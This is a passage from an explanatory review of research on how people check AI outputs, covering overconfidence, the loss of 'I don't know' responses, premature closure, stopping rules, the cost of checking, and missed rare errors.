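The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per question. These participants got fewer questions right, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% versus 74.6%). General trust in AI made a bigger difference. In the first experiment, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow one.

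### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people answered correctly, but not whether they would have preferred not to answer. That option matters in checking because saying "I don't know" sends a doubtful output to someone better placed to judge it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the option in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

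All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. Participants never saw the name of the model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

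In Study 1a, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers used wrong answers it had produced earlier. Participants then answered "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it.

The other three studies added payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 2, participants also reported their confidence after each question. Study 3 dropped the confidence question in case it encouraged guessing, and included a reminder of the payment rule with every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, whether or not participants wanted it.

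| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer of them right. Some must therefore have accepted wrong answers from the AI on questions they would have answered correctly on their own.

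In Study 2, without financial incentives, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI. If these ratings are read as probabilities, people working alone were close to calibrated on average, since they got 28% right, while people with AI were overconfident by about 66 points. People working alone look slightly better calibrated than they were, because their average includes ratings for questions they declined to answer, which were presumably low. This hardly affects the result for people with AI, who almost never declined.

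Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction did not hold. In Study 2, money made no significant difference to how often people declined. In Study 3, with constant reminders, it raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it, a difference that was not significant. Money improved accuracy more when AI was present. Participants offered money consulted the AI less often (4.5 times out of six in Study 3, compared with 5.3 for those not offered it) and got more answers right.

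The prospect of losing money did not bring back "I don't know" because participants using AI expected to be right. With equal gains and losses, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants who had both AI and money at stake in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. In fact they got 17% right and about 81% wrong, a loss of roughly 38 cents over six questions under the payment rule. People without AI would have lost about 8 cents.

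The stakes were small, and larger ones might work better. The researchers also did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere, so accuracy could have improved because people thought more or because they used a search engine.

### Feeling able to prove an answer

People may also be too sure that they could justify an answer if asked. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey contained the same four mathematical problems, and participants could use ChatGPT. The hardest was to find the most profitable plan under a set of constraints.

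In the last survey, 93.8% of respondents thought their solution to this problem was correct, and 80.0% said they could prove it. Only 11 of 23 people (47.8%) had solved it. If the same people answered all the questions, about a third of them must have believed they could prove that a wrong solution was correct.

They may not have been the same people. In a group of this size, 93.8% can only mean 15 out of 16, so some participants skipped that question. The volunteers came from one campus, no comparison group worked without access to AI, and nobody asked participants to produce the proofs. One of the paper's summary tables also gives the share of correct solutions as 13.0%, which contradicts its own count of 11 out of 23. The study illustrates the problem reasonably well but is poor evidence of how common it is.

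### Rejecting good advice

Older research on advice suggests that overconfidence may make people accept too little from AI, rather than too much. As Marcoccia and colleagues note, people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when meeting in the middle would be more accurate.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar with AI. They asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge 30 factual statements each. Participants saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to be well calibrated. They could search the web, earned more for accurate answers, and learned after each statement whether it was true.

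Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and copying the AI would have given 73.3%. The figures are close because participants improved on the AI for some statements and did worse than it on others. When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, because they found things out for themselves. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

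Agarwal and colleagues then estimated that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own knowledge and findings. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1, and a checker finds evidence that favors "false" by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 4 × 1/2 = 2, or a 67% chance that the statement is true, so the checker should accept it. If the checker treats the same evidence as favoring "false" by 6 to 1, the odds become 4 × 1/6, or a 40% chance, and the checker rejects a statement that is probably true.

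Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%. They let the AI's certainty guide how long they looked, and then were too confident in the little they had found.

In a second experiment, people overruled an AI system at detecting lies, which untrained people do at about chance level. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 participants written accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines, some of them partly made up. A fictitious lie detector gave a verdict on each, with a level of confidence. Participants whose detector was right 89% of the time followed it more than those whose detector was right 54% of the time. But the higher the detector's stated confidence, the further participants departed from its verdict, especially when the verdict was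 that someone was lying. Their involvement made the detector's judgments worse or left them no better.

Some participants overrated their own ability to detect lies, which explains part of this. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people assume honesty by default and dislike accusing anyone. The scale, which ran from −50 for a certain lie to 50 for a certain truth, may also contribute. Participants who ignored the detector and answered near the middle would have been further from its high-confidence verdicts than from its low-confidence ones.

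These results are compatible with those of Shaw and Nave and of Marcoccia and colleagues. People who judge a statement or a story usually have an opinion of their own, and overconfidence in it makes them resist the AI. People who can't remember the colour of a football shirt have no answer of their own, so they take the AI's and become confident in it. The form of the advice may matter too, since the fact-checkers and lie-spotters saw a number and the others read an answer in sentences. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment here varied both the form of the advice and whether people had their own opinion. It suggests that the same checker could accept too much on an unfamiliar subject and reject too much on a familiar one.

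### Do misleading questions exaggerate overconfidence?

Many of these experiments used questions on which people or machines were likely to fail, which can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. Suppose someone uses a rule of thumb that gives the right answer to 80 of every 100 everyday questions, and is 80% confident each time. They are perfectly calibrated. A researcher who wants to study mistakes then picks all 20 questions on which the rule fails and 20 on which it works. The person gets 50% of those 40 questions right but is still 80% confident, so they appear overconfident by 30 points.

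Jones and colleagues looked for questions that people find difficult and tested them on 90 students without any AI. The students were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, but their average confidence was 64.3%. The psychologist Asher Koriat has found that confidence tends to follow the answer most people would give, so questions with a popular wrong answer will produce many confident errors, as probably happened in these experiments.

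The same applies to choosing an AI that fails. A confidence of 75.9 would be about right if the chatbot were correct three times in four, and participants in the film experiments may have expected that level of accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest of their questions correctly. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of Shaw and Nave's work, acknowledges that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people.

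Selection can't explain all of the overconfidence, however. Agarwal and colleagues drew their statements at random from a database of nearly 42,000. When participants said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time, and when they said it was definitely true, it was false 16% of the time. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the database's labels. The researchers reviewed 50 labels, disagreed with three and could not decide on another three, but mistakes at that rate would hardly account for the 29%.

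Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows roughly how much selection matters. The chatbot was right on about half the questions, and average overconfidence was about 26 points. If the chatbot had been right on 95% and participants had otherwise behaved the same, their accuracy would have been about 73% and their overconfidence about 10 points. The objection is therefore correct about averages, and 26 points is not a general measure of human overconfidence, let alone the 66 from the film questions.

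On the remaining 5% of questions, though, participants would still have been about 82% confident and 38% correct. Those are the questions that matter to anyone relying on a checker to catch errors. The calculation may even understate the problem, since people would probably question a chatbot less if it were nearly always right. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when the AI is usually correct.

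## Premature closure: stopping before the error is found

A checker who already feels sure of a verdict has little reason to open the next document, even if it would change their mind. Doctors call this *premature closure*, and they studied it in misdiagnosis long before people began checking chatbots' answers.

For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists (specialists in adult medicine) from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed what had contributed to each error. They judged seven cases to be nobody's fault and found 548 contributing factors in the other 93, or about six per case. Organisational faults, such as poor communication, contributed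 to 65% of cases, and faults in thinking contributed to 74%.

Premature closure was the most common single cause of the diagnostic errors. Graber and colleagues define it as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Doctors seldom erred because they lacked knowledge. But the collection included only errors, and doctors also stop considering alternatives when they are right. Without correct diagnoses for comparison, we can't tell whether the doctors who erred stopped earlier than usual.

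In checking, premature closure means accepting a conclusion and ending the search before examining the evidence that would overturn it. It does not include running out of time before forming a view, or examining the crucial evidence and misreading it. The term applies only if such evidence exists. If two checkers stop at the same point and accept their citations, one real and one invented, only the checker who accepted the invented citation has closed prematurely. Identifying a case therefore requires knowing the ground truth.

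### Neighbouring mistakes

Suppose an AI-drafted brief cites a real court decision to support a rule that the court rejected. Four lawyers check the citation, and all of them accept it.

A checker looks up the name of a case cited in an AI output, sees that the decision exists and moves on. This is premature closure, because reading the decision would have exposed the error.

The second may spend as long reading the decision as a proper check would take, but looks for sentences that support the brief and finds one where the court summarises the losing side's argument. This is *confirmation bias*, which *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes as seeking evidence for a hypothesis one already holds and ignoring evidence against it.

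The third checker notices a wrong page number, corrects it, and feels that the job is done. Radiologists call this *satisfaction of search*. After finding one abnormality on a scan, people tend to stop looking for others. It can also happen across outputs, as when a lawyer catches one fake citation and accepts the rest without checking them.

The fourth checker reads everything with an open mind but doesn't know enough law to see that the court rejected the rule, so spending longer on the document would not have helped. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* lists knowledge gaps like this one separately from cognitive biases.

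Real errors are harder to sort into types because several can combine. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes how this can happen. A doctor fixes on one striking feature of a case (*anchoring*) and should then adjust by looking for evidence for and against that first idea. Premature closure ends the adjustment too early, while confirmation bias distorts it. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* counted 168 instances of 25 biases in 30 emergency department cases. Anchoring occurred in 16 cases, confirmation bias and premature closure in 10 each, and satisfaction of search in nine. On average, premature closure came earlier in the sequence of biases than confirmation bias did. This is odd, because premature closure is supposed to end the search, but the two averages may come from different cases.

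Such counts depend heavily on who does the counting. In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on research into clinical reasoning, Norman (2026) notes that researchers have tried and failed to show that reviewers agree on which biases a case contains. We should therefore also be cautious about the ranking that Graber and colleagues gave to premature closure.

### Being sure enough to stop

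The simplest psychological account of how people decide to stop is the *discrepancy reduction model*, in which a person sets a target, such as being 90% sure, and works until their confidence passes it. Final confidence should then be close to the target, however long the person took. In practice, people tend to be less confident in the answers that took them longer. The model also implies that someone who never reaches the target will go on thinking forever.

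Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, proposed a *diminishing criterion model*, in which people still become more confident as they work, but their target for confidence falls over time. The table compares the two models using invented numbers. In it, *t* is the time in seconds, and the person stops as soon as their confidence reaches the target.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
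|---|---|---|
| Confidence after *t* seconds | 85 + *t* | 30 + 0.5*t* |
| Fixed target of 90 | Stops after 5 seconds, 90% sure | Stops after 120 seconds, 90% sure |
| Falling target of 90 − *t* | Stops after 2.5 seconds, 87.5% sure | Stops after 40 seconds, 50% sure |

To test the idea, Ackerman gave 44 students 30 word puzzles. Each puzzle showed three words, such as *pine*, *crab* and *sauce*, and the students had to find a fourth that goes with all of them (*apple*). They rated their confidence three seconds after a puzzle appeared and every 15 seconds after that. Confidence rose as they worked on a puzzle, but they were still least confident in their slowest answers. In one group, students' confidence averaged 33% when they started their second-fastest quarter of puzzles, and they kept working. On their slowest quarter, they gave answers at that same average confidence.

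Half of the students had the option to answer "don't know", and 19 of those 22 did so at least once, after an average of 57 seconds. They still submitted other slow answers they had little confidence in.

People may also have low confidence in slow answers because they treat slowness as a sign that a problem is hard, in line with the research on fluency. But if this were the only cause, confidence should have fallen as the seconds passed, and the students' ratings rose instead. Ackerman accepts that both effects may operate. Ackerman's *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014) adds that low rewards and time pressure led people to compromise more as they spent longer on a problem.

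A second experiment in 2013 gave 40 students 12 misleading problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. The 20 students who could answer "don't know" got 47% right, and only six of them ever used that option. The other 20 got 44% right. These students were more confident than those given the word puzzles, who had got 56.5% right with the option and 48% without it. Again, the students were most confident in their quickest answers.

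Under either model, people can accept a wrong answer that immediately feels right. If "10 cents" comes to mind with 95% confidence and the target is 90%, they stop there. The falling target explains why people settle for a doubtful answer to a hard question, but a checker who accepts a false answer that reads smoothly may never have lowered their target.

### Giving up

In the 2013 model, people answer "don't know" only as a last resort, when they run out of time. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) used three experiments with 596 people to examine when people give up, and added a third stopping rule. People submit an answer when their confidence passes the falling target or when they reach their time limit, and under the new rule they give up when their confidence drops below a lower threshold.

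In the first experiment, participants completed analogies (a chick is to a hen as a calf is to what?), rated their confidence and then chose whether to submit each answer. A correct answer earned two points, a wrong one lost two and declining to submit scored zero. Participants declined 13% to 15% of the time. Their confidence averaged 30% to 39% in the answers they withheld and 73% to 81% in those they submitted. The withheld answers were right only 30% to 37% of the time, so declining raised their scores.

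The longer participants took, the less confident they were in the answers they submitted, as in the earlier studies. Confidence in the answers they held back showed no such trend, which suggests a constant threshold. The threshold must be higher than the 30% to 39% average, because that average includes answers that participants considered almost hopeless.

Ackerman then gave some people a strong reason to decline. They started with a bonus of 60 pence and lost four pence for every wrong answer, so the best strategy was to decline everything immediately. Only one of 63 people did. The group declined 23% of the time, compared with 12% under the balanced payments. Again, their confidence when declining did not depend on how long they had taken.

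A steady threshold helps explain why people in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments almost stopped answering "I don't know" once they had a chatbot. In the second study, participants with AI were, on average, far more confident than Ackerman's participants were when they gave up, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

### The feeling that a first answer is right

In the psychologist Valerie Thompson's experiments, people give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels and then reconsider it for as long as they like. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, report that when this *feeling of rightness* is strong, people spend little time rethinking and are unlikely to change their minds. Answers that come quickly to mind feel right whether or not they are correct.

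Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, also found that people spend less time rethinking an answer when it feels right. Forty students judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed from their premises. The correlation between how right the first answer felt and how long students rethought it averaged −0.44. Students rethought for an average of 20.1 seconds when they changed their answer and 11.4 seconds when they kept it. In half of the trials, the researchers slowed the computer mouse, which added about three seconds to giving the first answer. The delay did not change how right the answer felt, which suggests that the feeling depends on how easily people think of an answer, not on how long they take to enter it.

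Rethinking did not help much, however. With the normal mouse, students got 62.7% right at first and 63.1% after taking as long as they wanted. With the slow mouse, their accuracy rose from 56.7% to 60.8%. A strong feeling of rightness may make people stop searching early, but a longer search would not necessarily have found the error.

These students were rethinking their own answers, whereas a checker starts from someone else's. A study that Ackerman and Thompson cite is closer to checking, because people judged proposed solutions to anagrams. The researchers varied the delay before each solution appeared. Ackerman and Thompson take the result as evidence that ease of processing causes the feeling of certainty. An AI system typically supplies its solution within seconds.

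### Doctors whose confidence barely fell

A 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, recounted in *Bold and Wrong*, found that doctors' confidence hardly drops on hard cases, which makes it a poor guide to when to stop. The researchers asked 118 US general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors saw the history first, then the physical examination, the general test results and finally the definitive test results. After each stage they gave up to three possible diagnoses and said how confident they were.

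The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. If we read the scale as a probability, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

Before showing the definitive results, Meyer and colleagues asked the doctors what else they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion or a reference book. More confident doctors requested fewer additional tests, as one would expect if confident doctors stop looking sooner. The doctors did request more reference materials for harder cases, so they had some sense of the difficulty. The link between confidence and test requests was a correlation on four written cases. It doesn't show that lowering a doctor's confidence would lead to more tests, or that the tests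 would reveal the right diagnosis.

### Timing medical students

Researchers have usually inferred premature closure from the conclusions people reached. For example, Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, gave 75 medical students and doctors cases in which inconsistent information appeared midway, and looked for what helped them overcome closure. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe closure more directly by timing how long people read.

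In one study, 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each read 12 written cases based on real patients. Each student saw four cases in a plain version, four with a misleading detail at the start and four with it at the end. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer had pain in the upper abdomen, and the misleading detail was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. A student who fixed on the operation might diagnose a return of the cancer. The correct diagnosis was cirrhosis of the liver, and the later screens contained strong hints of it, such as an enlarged liver with an irregular surface.

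Students saw the history, physical examination and laboratory tests on separate screens and moved on when they were ready. Two experts marked the diagnoses, giving half a point for partly correct ones.

| | No misleading detail | Detail at the start | Detail at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors that matched the misleading detail (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
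| Seconds per word, whole case | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |
| Seconds per word, physical examination | 0.486 | 0.410 | 0.466 |
| Seconds per word, laboratory tests | 0.538 | 0.480 | 0.449 |

When the misleading detail came at the start, students were less than half as accurate and read 11% faster. At that speed, a 200-word case would take about 87 seconds instead of 98. If the detail had left them undecided between two diagnoses, we would expect them to have read more slowly.

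Al Essa and colleagues caution that faster reading does not prove premature closure. Students may have kept reading mainly to confirm their first idea, which would be confirmation bias. The researchers also told the students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, adding that "the first impression is often correct". These instructions may have encouraged the behaviour the researchers were looking for. The participants were also students, who got only about a quarter of the cases right even without a misleading detail.

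Another difficulty is that a misleading detail at the end led to nearly as many matching errors as one at the start (0.30 against 0.33), although students did not read the late-detail cases significantly faster than the plain ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the early and late versions either. So a misleading detail can cause most of its harm without making anyone stop early.

### A bias or a consequence?

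Al Essa and colleagues see premature closure as a consequence of the confidence that doctors place in an early, mistaken hypothesis, and they blame the misleading information. Textbook lists instead treat it as a bias in its own right, a tendency that some people have and others might unlearn. Al Essa and colleagues did not measure the students' confidence, so that part of their explanation is an inference, but the experiments on stopping rules make it a reasonable one.

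In a commentary on their study, Norman agrees that closure is a convenient label for how someone arrived at a wrong diagnosis, but he doubts that the students' errors show any bias. To a student, the misleading detail is one more clinical finding, and a perfectly rational diagnostician would take it into account.

Suppose the other findings in a case favour cirrhosis over cancer by 3 to 1, and the misleading detail is four times as common in patients with cancer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds become 3 × 1/4, or 3 to 4, so cancer is now the better guess. The order of the findings makes no difference, because the numbers can be multiplied in any order. Norman used an AI system to model this kind of reasoning on the cirrhosis case and says it confirmed the argument.

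His argument can explain most of the drop in accuracy, but not why students read faster only when the detail came first, since order should not matter to a rational diagnostician who uses all the data. The evidence for premature closure in this experiment therefore rests on the reading times, which the instruction to hurry may have affected.

The best way to help checkers depends on which side of the dispute is right. If premature closure is a habit, checkers might learn to notice it in themselves, though Norman sees little evidence that teaching people to recognise biases reduces diagnostic errors. If it follows from misplaced confidence, what a checker sees first and already knows should matter more. Al Essa and colleagues emphasise knowledge, citing earlier experiments in which misleading information had no effect on doctors who knew which findings distinguish similar diseases.

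That seems to contradict Graber and colleagues, who rarely found faulty knowledge behind diagnostic errors. Both may be right, because a doctor can know two diseases well without knowing the finding that tells them apart, and a reviewer reading the records afterwards might not count that as faulty knowledge.

### An AI output as an early hypothesis

Someone checking an AI output sees the conclusion, often with reasons attached, before looking at the evidence, whereas a doctor with a new patient usually hears some of the facts before forming a hypothesis. The checker is in a similar position to Al Essa's students after they read a misleading detail on the first screen. If the output is plausible and fluent, the checker's confidence may start high enough to meet even a demanding threshold for stopping.

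Unlike the students, who had not been warned about misleading details, checkers know their job is to find mistakes. People can also resist a conclusion that comes from a machine, as the lie-detection experiment showed. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues fits the stopping-rule account better, since people spent less time on a statement when the AI was certain about it.

There is little direct evidence on premature closure among people checking AI-written text. Some researchers have recorded how long checkers take or where they look, but these records seldom show whether a checker stopped before reaching the error.

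The most useful timings come from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. For example, it might ask whether they wanted to fit a smart lock themselves, then follow their answer but recommend an arrangement that missed the installation deadline.

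People who had answered the questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations than the others did and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They felt better understood but did not report greater trust in AI generally. Within this group, people were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the questions had covered, as if they considered that part settled.

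This is what premature closure would look like, but as in the experiment with medical students, a shorter review doesn't show what people were thinking. The recommendations in the question group also matched people's stated preferences, so reviewing them less may have been partly reasonable. And the instructions never mentioned errors, although 143 of 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI.

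A small pilot study by Zheng and colleagues is more informative about evidence people leave unexamined. Each of 21 participants saw one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its own source. Six people spotted the broken requirement, which they could find by rereading the instructions. Only one spotted the factual error, which required comparing the recommendation with the source.

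*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found from eye movements that people reading chatbot responses pay more attention to the early part than to the rest. With longer responses, they spend more time on the early part and progress more slowly. An error near the end might therefore be easier to miss, though gaze records alone can't show that anyone missed it.

Software practitioners looked at complex passages of code for up to 60% longer when the passages were labelled as AI-generated, according to *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026). The study tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code that humans had written, some of it falsely labelled. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change with the label. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not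 measure whether reviewers found them, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped.

In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), technologists classifying short stretches of sleep recordings took only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds longer when the recommended classification was wrong. That average may combine a few people who stopped to think with many who noticed nothing. Radiology could provide better data, because researchers can record where a reader looks on a scan. But *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of simulated computer prompts, had just three readers and did not evaluate how they behaved when a prompt was false.

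A long check isn't necessarily a good one either. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, evaluators used their full three minutes and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose spent longer considering an AI system's advice but were, if anything, more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

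## How much checking is enough

Stopping early also leaves more time to check other outputs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing AI agents adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. This is often sensible. Reading a lunch menu as closely as a contract wastes effort, even if the menu turns out to contain a mistake.

### When another look pays

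Checking an output again is worthwhile when the chance of finding an error, multiplied by the harm that finding it would avoid, outweighs the time and effort of the check. The chance of finding an error is the probability that the output is wrong multiplied by the probability that the check would reveal the error if there is one.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the time spent checking with the time lost to errors. A reviewer can check every line of a draft with nine lookups of three minutes each, and an error that escapes loses ten hours. Checking everything takes 27 minutes and can save 600, so it saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewers in this experiment were AI systems. Almost every one checked either nothing or everything, and they switched between the two close to the break-even point. But their instructions included the times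 and the error rate, which people usually have to guess.

Who bears the harm also matters. If an escaped error loses the firm ten hours but the reviewer only one, the reviewer's break-even point is 27/60, or 45%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. In the model, workers have no psychological biases and weigh tradeoffs correctly, yet some check less than their employer would want. A small difference in how well two workers detect errors can also lead one to verify the AI's work and the other to pass it on unread.

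### What a clean look is worth

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks, and *d* the chance that one look finds an error if there is one. A wrong output survives one look with probability 1 − *d*. If the looks are independent, it survives *k* of them with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*. Wrong outputs that survive therefore make up *p*(1 − *d*)^*k* of the total. Assume that the checker never rejects a correct output, so that all of the correct ones, a share of 1 − *p*, survive too. The chance that an output is still wrong after *k* clean looks is then

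*p*(1 − *d*)^*k* / [*p*(1 − *d*)^*k* + 1 − *p*].

The residual error rate depends on the catch rate, which rises with each check. Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong and the checker wants to get the risk of error below 5%.

| Clean looks | Risk if *d* = 0.8 | Risk if *d* = 0.3 | Risk if *d* = 0.8 for half of the errors and 0 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 14.9% | 13.0% |
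| 2 | 1.0% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 4.0% | 11.1% |

A checker who believes that *d* is 0.8 stops after one clean look, thinking the risk is 4.8%. If *d* is really 0.3, the risk is 14.9%, and overconfidence in their own skill has left the checker four short of the five clean looks needed to reach the target. They can't tell this from the first look, because a clean look feels the same to a good checker and a poor one.

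Five may be too few in practice. Someone who rereads a paragraph the same way will probably miss the same errors again, so their looks are not independent and the risk falls more slowly than in the table.

In the last column, the checker's method can't detect half of the errors. Repeated checks remove the detectable errors but leave the rest, so the risk never falls below 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11.1%. Rereading a book manuscript has the same limit when invented quotations sound like the speaker, as does rerunning the same simple tests on a program.

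Under the cost-benefit rule, the checker should stop after five clean looks, because a sixth has almost no chance of finding anything. But the output still has an 11.1% chance of being wrong. If an error would lose ten hours, accepting the output carries an expected loss of about 67 minutes, and a different method that exposed half of the hidden errors would be worth up to 33 minutes of the checker's time. The low value of another similar look is therefore a poor reason to accept an output.

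Some errors seem to escape every method of a given kind. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and some by deleting necessary information. Together, the AI reviewers caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments in the US food-assistance programme, assumes that AI can detect only certain types of error. Even when the AI detected those types perfectly, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 21 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in cases the AI did not flag, raised the number to 27.

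### Why people miss rare errors

The value of *d*, treated so far as a fixed property of the checker, also depends on how common the errors are. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs were much more likely to miss a tool when tools seldom appeared. In later experiments of this kind, making targets rarer has raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

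Experience does not remove the tendency to miss rare things. WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011) reports that radiologists missed 12% of cancers when they read a set of 100 cases in one sitting, and 30% when cases came up in the clinic, where cancer is rare. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports the same weakness in people who had just learned to screen bags. The most extreme figures come from a smartphone game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may also have found the rarest items harder to recognise because they were less familiar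 with them.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. The increase in evidence demanded tended to be larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

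Demanding more evidence can be rational. Suppose a checker judges how suspicious each output seems, and wrong outputs average two standard deviations higher than correct ones. The checker rejects anything above some threshold. The table shows two thresholds for 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. The first is halfway between the two averages, and the second maximizes the number of correct verdicts.

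| | Halfway threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 84 | 46 |
| False acceptances | 16 | 54 |
| False rejections | 143 | 16 |
| Right verdicts | 84% | 93% |
| Cost, at 10 hours per false acceptance and 10 minutes per false rejection | about 180 hours | about 540 hours |

A checker who raises the threshold is right more often but misses more than half of the errors. This triples the damage, because a missed error here does more harm than a false alarm. Raising the threshold would be sensible if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful.

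Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. People checking AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on them. But the effect can occur without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells, knowing that only one in ten was cancerous. They received no feedback after the practice rounds and missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

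Haste and drifting attention may also explain why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many people who missed a rare target had seen it but pressed the usual key too quickly, and corrected themselves when they had the chance. Haste can't explain every miss, because in harder searches people still missed rare targets more often than common ones when researchers slowed them down and let them correct their answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Attention could plausibly drift in the same way when someone reads many correct AI summaries in a row.

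### A test with simulated AI

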